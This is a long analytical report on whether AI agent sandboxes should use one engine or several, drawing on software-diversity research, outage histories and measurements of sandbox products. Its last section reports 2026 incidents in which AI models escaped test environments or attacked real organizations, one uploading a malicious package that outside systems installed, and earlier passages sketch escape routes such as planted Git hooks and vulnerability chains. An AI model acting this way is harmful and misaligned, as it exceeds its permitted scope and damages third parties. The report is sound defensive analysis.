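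Much of the disagreement comes from treating all attacks as alike. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, separated attacks into three classes after a workshop in October 2007. The workshop addressed a concern of the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers and wanted to know whether this was dangerous. The 18 speakers included John Knight, of the Knight–Leveson experiment.

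The workshop report *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) defines the classes by who introduces the weakness. The last column of the table below applies these classes to agent sandboxes.

| Class of attack | Who introduces the weakness | Effect of a monoculture | Example in an agent sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The administrator or user | Helps, because experts can prepare one careful setup | A writable folder lets the agent plant a Git hook |
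| Technology | The software's developers | Hurts, because one exploit works everywhere | A bug in gVisor's Sentry or in KVM |
| Trust | The architect of the system or network | Helps somewhat, because a mixed group has more ways in | One agent adds malicious code to a repository that other machines trust |

Attacks that exploit configuration mistakes favor standardization. Suppose a company lets its agents read one folder, write to another and contact two internet domains. If it uses three sandbox engines, someone has to write and check that policy in three languages, and a mistake in any of them leaves some machines exposed. An expert can write the policy once if there is only one engine. Jim Hurley, an analyst at the Aberdeen Group, made a similar point in 2003, telling E-Commerce Times that access-control policies, not a lack of variety, were at the root of insecure systems.

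A single policy has limits because agents do different jobs. The workshop report acknowledges that banning all downloaded software would make the Air Force's computers much less useful. A coding agent that can't install packages is also less useful, and its user will ask for an exception. If a company grants hundreds of exceptions, its agents will still use the same engine but will no longer share one configuration.

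Diversity helps against technology attacks, since an exploit for one engine usually won't work on another. Birman and Schneider expected these attacks to become more common once standardization had removed the easier targets. They also warned that an attacker who compromises a virtual machine manager controls every server running on it. A sandbox service may run many customers' microVMs on one physical machine, so a successful escape could reach several customers at once even if the rest of the fleet used other engines.

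Trust attacks exploit the fact that machines accept code or data from one another. Suppose agents in three kinds of sandbox all contribute to one code repository, and every machine runs whatever is in it. An attacker can target the weakest sandbox, insert malicious code into the repository and wait for the other machines to run it. If all the agents used the same kind of sandbox, there would be only one design to attack, though a successful attack would be just as bad. Diversity is a disadvantage here only because it gives attackers more designs to target, and restricting each agent to its own branch would remove most of that disadvantage.

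The Cowork upload was also a trust attack, because the proxy assumed that any request to Anthropic's servers was harmless.

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture, add artificial diversity to defend against technology attacks, and reduce how much the machines trusted one another. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they call a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense". Their advice depends on their belief that configuration attacks were the most common kind, which they had no data to confirm. According to the workshop report, only the National Security Agency was likely to have such data. For agent sandboxes, too, the first thing to establish is how common each kind of attack is, because a company that suffers mostly from badly written rules gains little from a second engine.

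### How random memory layout works

The artificial diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended was already in Windows Vista. It is meant to interrupt a common attack, the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, such as a file name, but fails to check the input's length. An attacker sends a longer input, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory. That memory may include a return address, which determines the instruction the processor will run next. The attacker replaces it with the address of code that helps the attack.

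Early attackers put their own code in a program's input and made the program run it. Operating systems then began marking memory that holds data as non-executable, so attackers turned to code already in the program, such as the system function that opens a network connection. This works only if they know the function's address. When every copy of Windows loaded the function at the same place, an attacker could find its address on one computer and use it on millions.

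Address space layout randomization (ASLR) changes where code is loaded in memory. In *Address Space Layout Randomization in Windows Vista*, Microsoft security engineer Michael Howard explained that Vista loads each system library at one of 256 positions, chosen when the computer starts. On Howard's laptop, kernel32.dll was at address 77c10000 before a restart and at 77350000 afterwards. An attacker has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the right position, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

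If a worm tried its exploit once on each of a million vulnerable computers with independent layouts, it would take over about 3,900 of them and probably crash the attacked program on most of the other 996,000. The worm would spread far more slowly, but users would still lose work. For this reason, the workshop report describes artificial diversity as turning break-ins into outages, a poor tradeoff for a system that must stay available.

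Like Geer, Howard wanted Windows computers to look "different" to malware so that automated attacks would fail more often. Naraine (2006) reported in *Microsoft Finds (Random) Way to Secure Vista* that OpenBSD and the Linux security projects PaX and Exec Shield used the method before Microsoft did. Microsoft turned it on by default in a test version partly to find out which programs it would break. Geer told eWeek that the decision was a "total vindication", although Microsoft had adopted a form of diversity that did not affect its market share.

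That helps explain why this compromise spread when the 50% limit did not. Customers bought, managed and patched one product, and the computer varied where its code sat in memory. This variety still had drawbacks for memory and speed. Howard explained in Microsoft's *Alleged Bugs in Windows Vista's ASLR Implementation* that the library code could have had 32,768 possible positions instead of 256, but that this would have broken up the free memory and slowed programs down.

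### How attackers defeat it

A small number of possible memory positions is a serious weakness if the attacker can keep guessing. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine protected by PaX, and broke in after 216 seconds on average. Choosing a new random layout after every failed guess would only have doubled the work, from an average of about N/2 guesses for N fixed positions to about N. Modern 64-bit systems have far more addresses, which makes blind guessing much harder, but an attacker who finds a second flaw that reveals an address may not need to guess at all.

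Code inside a sandbox can find such a flaw more easily than a worm can, because it already runs on the machine and can make many different requests. A wrong guess against the engine may still crash the sandbox, which warns the operator, but an operator who automatically restarts crashed sandboxes without investigating will miss the warning.

Fast start-up can remove the variety altogether. Holmes, Waterman and Williams (2022) found that microVM systems such as Firecracker had cut steps from the boot process to save time, which left the guest's kernel without a random layout. They proposed that the monitor randomize the layout instead. Snapshots cause a related problem because an operator can skip booting by saving the memory of one running microVM and starting many copies from it. According to AWS, all Lambda microVMs launched from the same image version begin from the same snapshot.

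*Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that microVMs restored from the same snapshot may share their memory layout and random number generator state. An attacker who learned the layout of one copy could use it against the others. To counter this, operators can take new snapshots periodically or rearrange memory as each copy loads. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) addresses the wider problem of making clones unique again, which matters especially for cryptographic secrets. A shared guest layout mainly weakens the inner layer of defense by making the guest's kernel easier to take over. It does not by itself let an agent out of the microVM, because the monitor runs outside the guest and has its own memory layout.

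Even perfect randomization can't correct a wrong permission rule, because it leaves the program's intended behavior unchanged. If a rule lets agents write to the Git hook folder, an agent can plant the same hook in every sandbox that uses the rule, even if each has a different memory layout.

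## Shared flaws and outages in deployed systems

The monoculture debate of 2003 depended partly on how many flaws different products share, but hardly anyone had counted them. Researchers have since done so using the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government list of publicly known security flaws and the products each one affects.

*OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) compared 11 server operating systems from four families: Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD (a group of Unix descendants). The paper was concerned with intrusion-tolerant services, which run on several machines at once and keep giving correct answers while an attacker controls a few of them. This design offers little protection if one exploit works on every machine.

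Their extended study, *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2013), covers 2,270 flaws published between 1994 and 2011. For some of the 55 possible pairs, the numbers of shared flaws were:

| Pair of systems | All flaws | Without bundled applications | Without applications, exploitable over a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 | 125 | 40 |
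| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 120 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 28 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 49 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Garcia and colleagues put most weight on the last column because outsiders can reach a well-protected server only through the network. The middle column is more relevant to an agent sandbox, since the agent's code already runs on the machine and can also exploit local flaws.

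Most of the overlap is within families. Excluding applications, the shared flaws of all 55 pairs add up to 591, and the ten pairs within a family account for 462 of these. The other 45 pairs average fewer than three shared flaws each. A newer release of the same product adds little diversity. For example, 84% of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003.

Only seven of the network-exploitable flaws affected four or more systems. Three of them involved TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, and one involved DNS, which translates domain names into IP addresses. The TCP flaws let attackers disrupt a system but not read or change its data. The counts are consistent with Bill Sommerfeld's view that few exploitable flaws come from protocols themselves, but they also suggest that when a common standard does lead to a mistake, the mistake affects unusually many systems.

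Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past overlap in flaws helps predict future overlap. They used the flaws published up to 2005 to choose four systems for a service that could survive the loss of one machine, then checked the choice against the flaws published from 2006 to 2010. Four copies of Debian, the best single choice, would have shared nine flaws. A mixture of Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD would have had one flaw that affected two of the four machines. That is a large improvement, but only for a service that can keep running after losing one machine.

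### Substitutes for vulnerable applications

Han, Gao and Deng's *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity* studied flaws published in 2007, mainly in applications such as web servers, browsers and media players. Only 25 of the 1,825 vulnerable applications had no substitute.

Of the 2,627 NVD entries for applications, 2,037 each concerned only one product. The other 590 described 410 distinct flaws, because the NVD sometimes has a separate entry for each product with the same flaw. Of those 410 flaws, 29 affected products that could replace one another. These 29 were about 1% of all distinct application flaws, including those that affected only one product.

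When substitutes did share a flaw, the same attack usually worked on both. Han and colleagues found public exploit code for all the affected products in 20 of the 29 cases, and in 14 of those the code was the same. Some of these attacks only caused crashes or hangs. For example, three small web servers stopped working if someone requested many pages that did not exist.

The researchers compared the words in the entries' descriptions to find duplicates, then checked the matches by hand. This matched the entries for MagicISO and UltraISO, two disc-image programs that both mishandled a long file name in the same type of file. The method could easily miss entries that described the same mistake in different words, so 29 is probably an undercount.

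Running one application on several operating systems gave weaker protection. In a random sample of 300 flaws that each affected a single product, 137 were in products that ran on more than one operating system, and 116 of those 137 were present on more than one system. Han and colleagues argue that an attacker would still usually need different exploit code for each system, because memory layouts and system calls differ. These differences help against attacks that inject code, but not against design errors. For example, the game Dropteam sent players' passwords unencrypted regardless of the operating system.

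### Why the counts for Linux disagree

Garcia and colleagues were surprised by how few flaws the Linux systems shared, and suggested that this was because each distribution customizes its kernel. Han and colleagues, however, found that 71 of 111 Linux flaws for 2007 (64%) affected more than one distribution, because the distributions share a kernel.

The way the NVD records Linux kernel flaws may explain much of the difference. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, point out that the database treats the kernel as a separate product, so a search for flaws in Debian can miss a kernel flaw that Debian has. They added the kernel entries themselves when they studied more than 2,500 flaws in six server systems from late 2011 to late 2017. Kernel flaws made up about 40% of the total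 for the three Linux systems. In the earlier study, Debian had only 25 recorded kernel flaws in 18 years, compared with 153 for FreeBSD, so many of Debian's were probably missing.

Searching the database for two container products by name could be similarly misleading, because the results might show no flaws in common even though both products rely on the host's kernel.

The number of systems listed for a flaw isn't reliable either. The 2011 study counted one TCP flaw, CVE-2008-4609, in nine operating systems, and the 2013 study counted it in six. Red Hat was not among the six, although the company had said that some of its releases were affected. Garcia and colleagues warn that an entry doesn't show whether anyone tested each listed system, or whether other systems have the flaw.

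Another database gives a less favorable picture. Garcia and colleagues cite Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 vulnerability notes that the US government's computer emergency team published between 2000 and 2010, in which 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor. The NVD listed about 18 times as many flaws in the same period, and the shorter list may over-represent flaws that affect many products. The 21% also includes flaws shared by vendors whose products could not replace one another, so it is weak evidence of how often substitutes share flaws.

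### Running the same bugs on four databases

The best way to find out whether two products share a flaw is to test both for it. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007), in *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, did this with the database servers PostgreSQL, Interbase, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server. They collected 181 bug reports, most of which included the commands that triggered the bug. They then translated the commands into each product's dialect and ran them wherever possible. Few of these bugs were security flaws, but the results show how often complex products from different developers go wrong on the same input.

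No bug made more than two servers fail. Twelve bugs made two fail, and both servers gave the same wrong answer without an error message in only four of those cases. The largest overlap was between PostgreSQL, which is open-source, and Microsoft SQL Server, which is not. Seven of the 48 bugs that made at least one of them fail made both fail.

None of the 181 reports had been filed for more than one product. Yet 13 of the 111 bugs that could run on at least two products caused a failure in a product that the report did not name. A count based on the reports alone would have put the overlap at zero instead of about 12%. Security flaws are probably checked across products more than ordinary bugs are, but the NVD counts may still be too low for the same reason.

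A second round of 92 reports on newer versions of the two open-source servers produced five joint failures. One involved a rule that no two rows in a table may hold the same value. Suppose the rows contain 0, 1 and 2, and a user adds 2 to each. The command is valid because the final values, 2, 3 and 4, are all different. But PostgreSQL and Firebird, the successor to Interbase, checked the rule after changing each row. They refused the command because changing the 0 to 2 temporarily duplicated the 2 already in the table. Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server handled the command correctly.

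The other 70 bugs in the first round could be tested on only one product, usually because they involved features the other products lacked. A company that wants to switch freely between two databases has to avoid such features.

Gashi and colleagues also compared old and new releases of the same product. Of the 93 bugs that caused a failure in at least one of two PostgreSQL releases, 35 affected both. For Interbase and Firebird, the figure was 57 of 84. Pairs of different open-source products shared at most two bugs. Keeping some machines on an older release therefore gives partial protection against a bad update, but much less than a different product would. The older release may also lack fixes for security flaws that attackers already know about.

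Bug reports can't show how often users would encounter each bug. Gashi and colleagues also expect people to report subtle wrong answers less readily than crashes. A second database product would help most with detecting those wrong answers, so their study may understate the benefit of adding one. The comparable failure for a sandbox is an escape that causes no crash and nobody notices.

### One flaw, two patches

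Different products can share a flaw because they contain the same code. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that researchers disclosed in 2014, affected websites, operating systems and routers because they all used the library.

*The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, tracked 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Adobe Reader and Word, using five years of data from 8.4 million Windows computers. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two of the programs shared. Firefox and the email program Thunderbird, for instance, share some Mozilla libraries.

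The two programs usually received their fixes at different times, with a median gap of 11 days and a maximum of 118. The first fix can make the unpatched program less safe, because attackers can compare the fixed program's old and new versions to find the flaw, then exploit it in the unpatched one.

Even when both fixes are available, a computer may have only one of them installed. A user could have an up-to-date Flash plug-in in the browser but an old copy of the Flash library inside another program, Adobe Air. An attacker could then send a video file that opens in the old copy. Nappa and colleagues demonstrated a related attack. A malicious browser add-on replaced a patched Adobe Reader library with a vulnerable one left over from an earlier version, and the user would probably have believed that the problem was fixed.

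If two sandbox products use the same engine, a flaw in that engine could leave both exposed until each vendor ships a patch. A company that buys both has to wait for the slower vendor before all its machines are safe, so it would be better off with only the product that gets patched faster.

Patching was generally slow. When an exploit appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers that already had the fix was at most 14%. Automatic updates made patching much faster. This suggests a benefit to installing fixes as soon as possible, but Dumitraș (2015), one of the researchers, notes that doing so conflicts with reliability, since a hurried update can break other software on the machine.

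### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so when it crashed, Windows crashed too. The update disabled computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated the total at 8.5 million, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to delete the faulty file from them one by one.

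CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between its new detection rules, which referred to 21 input values, and the program, which supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the list.

Some customers had deliberately stayed one or two versions behind the latest release of Falcon, which should have given them time to hear about any problems. This didn't help, because the delay applied only to the program, and CrowdStrike sent the detection rules to everyone at once. Machines running different software versions can therefore still receive the same data at the same time.

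A hospital that used Falcon on half its Windows computers and a competitor's product on the rest would have kept the second half running. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected because the update was only for Windows, so the outage was partly a result of the Windows monoculture. A more direct cause was that so many large organizations relied on one security vendor. A company that ran Falcon on every computer could have lost all of them even if it used three brands of laptop and two versions of Windows.

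Diversity would have helped much less where every part of a business depends on the others. Suppose an airline uses one security product on its check-in computers and another on its crew-scheduling computers. A failure of either product would then stop flights. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over several days, in part because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the changes. To benefit from diversity, an airline would have to use both products within each department, so that some check-in desks and some scheduling machines keep working when one product fails.

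A second vendor would have divided one very large outage into two smaller ones, without making a faulty update any less likely. CrowdStrike could have achieved some of the same benefit by sending the update to a small group of customers first.

### Ethereum's independent clients

Ethereum, a blockchain maintained by thousands of computers, is one of the few large systems that deliberately rely on several independent programs for the same job. Each computer runs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which helps decide which blocks of transactions to accept. Several teams have written their own versions of each client from a common specification, and operators choose which to run.

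Participants called validators deposit currency and vote on each block. A block becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, when validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. The harm from a faulty client therefore depends on its share of the vote:

| Share of votes that depend on the faulty client | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Less than one-third | The other clients can keep finalizing blocks |
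| Between one-third and two-thirds | Finalization may stop until enough validators recover |
| More than two-thirds | The faulty client could finalize an invalid block |

On December 4, 2025, shortly after an upgrade to the main network, a fault appeared in Prysm, a consensus client. Certain outdated votes made Prysm repeatedly recalculate old states of the blockchain, until the computers running it were too overloaded to do their work. Prysm's developers reported that participation in voting fell to about 75% and that the network missed about 18% of its blocks over several hours. Validators that used Prysm lost income, but the network kept finalizing blocks because the other clients did not have the fault.

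The margin was not large, since finalization would have stopped if participation had fallen below 67%. Lighthouse, the most popular consensus client, ran on about half of the network at the time, so a similar fault in Lighthouse would probably have stopped finalization. Having many clients available isn't enough if most operators run the same one.

Ten months earlier, diversity had failed to protect Holesky, a test network. On February 24, 2025, developers tried an upgrade there that required execution clients to know the address of the contract that receives validators' deposits. Holesky's address differed from the main network's, and three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong one, although separate teams had written them in different programming languages. They accepted a block that correctly configured clients rejected, and the network split. Holesky did not finalize blocks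 again until March 10.

About the same number of independent clients were in use in both incidents. The Prysm fault came from one team's code, and the other teams had written theirs differently. The Holesky fault was in a setting that every team had to enter correctly, and three of them made the same mistake. Checking directly that each client had the right address would have prevented the Holesky failure with less work than adding another client.

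Holesky also shows the value of a test network. The developers found the mistake before the upgrade reached the network that carried real money.

### Flight-control computers

In an Airbus A320, computers interpret the pilots' commands and move the control surfaces. Airbus uses two types of flight-control computer, from different manufacturers and with different processors. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them, with separately written software for each. If the channels disagree, the computer switches itself off and another takes over. Airbus built in this diversity because it believed that no amount of testing could rule out a design fault in a single program, and that such a fault would affect every identical computer at once.

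Boeing chose instead to run the same source code on different processors in the 777. Each of the plane's three primary flight computers has three channels, which use processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, and a different compiler translates the code for each processor. Boeing had first planned to have separate teams write different programs. Its engineers abandoned that plan because the teams had to ask Boeing so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer really independent. The company decided to concentrate its effort on making one program correct.

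Boeing still guarded against a fault in that program. Pilots of a 777 can bypass the primary computers and send commands through simpler electronics, with fewer automatic protections. This fallback is easier to check than a second full-featured program would be, and it is less likely to contain the same mistake because it does much less. A sandbox might similarly back up a complicated engine with a small filter that blocks all but a few actions.

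Both designs protect individual aircraft but not a whole fleet. In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one type of flight-control computer, and in late November it called for urgent software or hardware changes on about 6,000 aircraft. The other computers on board gave each aircraft some protection, but airlines around the world had to interrupt flights in the same few days because so many aircraft had the same combination of computers. In sandbox terms, Airbus had stacked layers within each aircraft but had not split its fleet between different combinations.

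The two manufacturers' safety records can't show which approach is better, because serious flight-control failures are too rare and the aircraft differ in many other ways, including sensors, cockpits and maintenance.

### What goes unrecorded

Similar problems affect every comparison between organizations that use one system and those that use several, because nobody assigns the systems at random. A company that pays for two sandboxes probably has a larger security team than one that pays for one. If it has fewer breaches, the second sandbox may have contributed little. The bias can also run the other way, since the companies that attackers target most have the strongest reason to diversify.

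Popularity also distorts the records of flaws. Garcia and colleagues note that researchers pay less attention to software with few users. OpenSolaris had only 31 recorded flaws, compared with 426 for Solaris, and shared none with any version of Windows. But OpenSolaris appeared in the database for only a few years and had far fewer users, so one would expect a short list even if its code was no safer. A little-known sandbox engine could look secure and different from its competitors only because nobody has examined it.

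Successful defenses are even harder to count. If an agent breaks out of a container and a virtual machine stops it, the customer has no outage to report and may never learn that the first layer failed. Vendors may have logs of such events, but they are often reluctant to share them in detail. To estimate how much the second layer helps, researchers need to know both how often it worked and how often the two layers failed together, and without the logs they can count only the joint failures. Ethereum is an exception because its public ledger shows which validators missed their votes even when the network kept running.

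## Measurements and incidents from AI agent sandboxes

Agent sandboxes are too new to have the long records that operating systems and aircraft have, but researchers have begun to measure them directly. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products built on five engines. Three use microVMs: Arrakis runs on Cloud Hypervisor, E2B on Firecracker, and microsandbox on libkrun. The fourth, gVisor, is both a product and an engine. The fifth, Daytona, uses ordinary containers, which runc sets up.

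Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed all five sandboxes on one Linux server with default settings. They recorded which kinds of system call reached the host's kernel while each sandbox ran a light job (printing a line of text 100 times) and a heavier one (loading two data-analysis libraries 100 times).

| Product (engine) | Kind of engine | Kinds of system call, light job | Kinds of system call, heavier job |
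|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 5 | 8 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 13 | 13 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 22 | 25 |
| gVisor | Emulated kernel | 33 | 41 |
| Daytona (runc) | Container | 57 | 62 |

Each kind of call runs different kernel code that could contain a bug, so a lower number is generally better. The engines rank as expected from their designs.

These counts are for ordinary work, however. Code that has taken over an engine can try calls that ordinary work never needs, and the engine's own filter then determines which are allowed. Firecracker's filter permits 55 kinds of call and gVisor's permits 84. Cloud Hypervisor had a filter on 32 of its 33 threads. Neither microsandbox nor Daytona had one, so code that took over microsandbox could use more kinds of call than the 25 observed.

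Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested access to 14 kernel features and devices that past attacks on Linux have used. Code in gVisor could reach 5 of them, compared with 7 in E2B, 11 in microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis. The counts are hard to compare across types of engine, because in a microVM many of these requests reach only the guest's own kernel, but they show how much three microVM products can differ. Arrakis came last partly because its default setup lets guest programs run their own virtual machines, which gives an attacker more code to probe.

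A product can also prevent its customers from adding layers of protection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined seven standard Linux protections, such as system call filters and limits on the number of processes. An operator could add any missing protection to the three microVM products, except for one that the test server did not support. Daytona's customers could not add five of the seven without changing its source code, mainly because Daytona starts every container in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual safeguards. The researchers mostly inferred from source code and settings that a protection could be added, and did not check that the sandbox would still work with it.

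They also tested whether code inside a sandbox could read any of 28 details that could identify the host. It could read ten in Daytona, including disk serial numbers, two in gVisor, and none in E2B or microsandbox. However, the kernel version that gVisor reports to programs includes the word "gvisor". An attacker with exploits for several engines could therefore often find out which one to use, so a split fleet can't rely on attackers having to guess.

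### Published flaws and the search for more

In the two years to May 20, 2026, the five engines had 11 published security flaws between them.

| Engine | Published flaws | Escapes or possible escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 |
| runc | 4 | 4 |

Each of the 11 flaws is listed for only one engine, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to split a fleet across engines. But 11 is a small number, and Gashi and colleagues' database experiments showed that reports can easily miss a flaw that two products share.

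Different engines had similar kinds of flaws. In Firecracker, a helper program could follow a symbolic link and overwrite a file on the host. Three of runc's four flaws, all published on November 5, 2025, also involved how it sets up files and paths for a container. The possible escapes in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor were both memory errors in code for virtual devices. An exploit for one engine would not work on another, but the engines' developers seem to have had trouble with the same tasks, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

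The host's Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, more than 300 times as many as the five engines together. Most are probably irrelevant to a sandbox, because they concern hardware or features that an agent can't reach. But any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger could let an agent escape from a container. MicroVMs and gVisor are much less exposed to these flaws.

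Counts of published flaws also depend on how hard people look. Fuzzing, for example, finds flaws by automatically feeding a program huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs until something breaks. Of the five engines, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source projects, hosts two fuzzing programs for runc, but they cover only a narrow part of its code. Neither Firecracker's nor libkrun's public code has a fuzzer, although Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker privately.

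Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks only compile them and don't run them. One covers the virtual disk code that contained the possible escape. A security auditor from another project, Qubes OS, found that flaw by hand. Running the fuzzer might have found it earlier.

These findings give only limited support to the assumption that a popular engine gets more scrutiny, on which the case for one standard engine depends. Firecracker has more than twice as many GitHub stars as runc, and 16 times as many as libkrun, yet it has no public fuzzing. Stars are a crude measure of use, but the comparison suggests that popularity doesn't bring scrutiny unless somebody pays for it. A standard-setter could make continuous public fuzzing a condition of choosing an engine.

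Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published flaws, public fuzzer or academic study for libkrun. They leave it out of their ranking for flaws because the lack of published flaws could mean that nobody has looked for them. A company that moved half its fleet to libkrun to diversify would be accepting a risk that it could not estimate.

### Engine fixes and product updates

An engine's developers usually keep a reported flaw secret until they have a fix, then publish both together, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor have done this for all their published flaws, and runc has for 15 of 16. The typical delay between announcement and fix was therefore about 0 days, but this delay doesn't measure how long the developers took to fix the flaws.

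Google handles gVisor's flaws differently, releasing the fix first and announcing the flaw later. For the four most recent flaws, the fix came out between 165 and 458 days before the announcement. Customers who always ran the newest version were already protected when each flaw was announced. But a company that updates only when it sees a security announcement could have run a flawed version for more than a year after the fix, while attackers could study the change in gVisor's public source code.

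Most customers don't install an engine themselves. They use a product built on it, and get a fix only when the product's developers adopt the new version. This delay, the downstream lag, varied far more than the speed of the engine developers:

| Product | Engine updates as of May 2026 | Known fixes missing |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Continuous, since the product is the engine | None |
| Daytona, default installation | Arrive with Docker | None |
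| microsandbox | Every one to three months | None known, as libkrun has no published flaws |
| E2B, run by the customer | None for 399 days | A possible escape, fixed at least 44 days earlier |
| E2B, run by E2B | Not public | Unknown |
| Arrakis | None for at least 471 days | A leak of host data, fixed at least 90 days earlier, and a possible escape, fixed at least 7 days earlier |

Arrakis had gone 471 days without changing its engine version. Cloud Hypervisor put out 12 releases in that period, but the two most important fixes came near the end of it, so customers had been without them for 90 and 7 days.

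A standard engine would let one fix protect everyone at once, as its supporters argue, only if the standard also set a deadline for updates. Suppose 100 organizations all rely on Firecracker, 60 through a product that updates on the day of a release and 40 through one that takes six weeks. Before the fix, a single exploit works against all 100. Afterwards, 60 are safe, but the other 40 remain exposed for six weeks to a flaw that is now public.

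Even customers of the same product can have different security fixes. A Daytona customer who follows the instructions gets runc from Docker, with all the fixes. A customer who installs Ubuntu's runc package instead would lack the fixes for the three flaws from November 2025, because Ubuntu's maintainers judged the changes too intrusive for that release.

Patching can also reverse the order suggested by the first table. Arrakis made the fewest kinds of system call but had the most outdated engine, while Daytona had the weakest boundary but was fully up to date. Daytona would be the better target for an attacker with a new kernel exploit, but a published Cloud Hypervisor exploit would be more likely to work on Arrakis. Diversification doesn't solve this problem and adds work, because a company using three products has to track three update schedules.

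Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed a narrow threat model, in which one organization runs possibly hostile code on machines it controls. They left out attacks by one cloud customer on another, leaks through the processor's caches, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and network rules. They attempted no escapes and judged exposure from version numbers, although an old version may not contain the faulty code. They declined to rank the products overall because an operator who worries mostly about escapes would weigh the results differently from one who worries about slow updates.

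### Several brands on one engine

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's five products all have different engines, but overlap is much more common in the wider market. The table below combines Prasakis's list with products described earlier.

| Shared component | Products that rely on it |
|---|---|
| Firecracker | AWS Lambda, E2B, Vercel Sandbox |
| Docker's containers | Daytona (default installation), AIO, Yolobox |
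| Seatbelt, in Apple's kernel | Claude Code and Codex on macOS, Agent Safehouse, Fence, nono |
| Landlock, in the Linux kernel | Codex on Linux, Landrun, nono |
| bubblewrap | Claude Code on Linux, Fence |

A company could let its Mac developers choose among Claude Code, Codex, Agent Safehouse, Fence and nono. Each has its own rules about files and networks, but all five rely on Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, so a flaw in Seatbelt could defeat them all.

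A fleet that uses Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox has three separate monitors, but on Linux all three depend on KVM in the host's kernel. To avoid sharing KVM, part of the fleet would have to use another kind of engine or another operating system.

Buyers can't always find out what a vendor's sandboxes run on. Prasakis lists Daytona as using both containers and microVMs, and notes that the company moved its code to private repositories in June 2026. E2B does not disclose which version of Firecracker its cloud uses. A company that wants sandboxes that actually differ will have to ask vendors for the engine, its version and the host's kernel, and ask again whenever the product changes.

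Many agents run without any sandbox. Prasakis informally surveyed 68 users of coding agents, and fewer than 40% ran the agents in one. The respondents came mostly from Prasakis's own contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, so the figure is only a rough indication. If most developers use no sandbox, a second engine won't help them, and a policy that makes sandboxes more awkward to use could do more harm than a shared flaw.

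### One evaluator and three AI companies

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had left test environments and entered other organizations' computers. OpenAI announced the first case on July 21. Its models broke out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Prasakis describes a chain of vulnerabilities leading from the sandbox through local networks to the internet. An agent that can find such a chain may also be able to defeat stacked layers one at a time.

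The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In these tests, a model tries to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic found six runs, grouped into three incidents, in which Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organizations.

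Claude was told in the prompts that there was no internet connection, but the test environments, which belonged to the outside evaluator Irregular, had one, so Claude reached real systems without breaking out of anything. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real site. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the last, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

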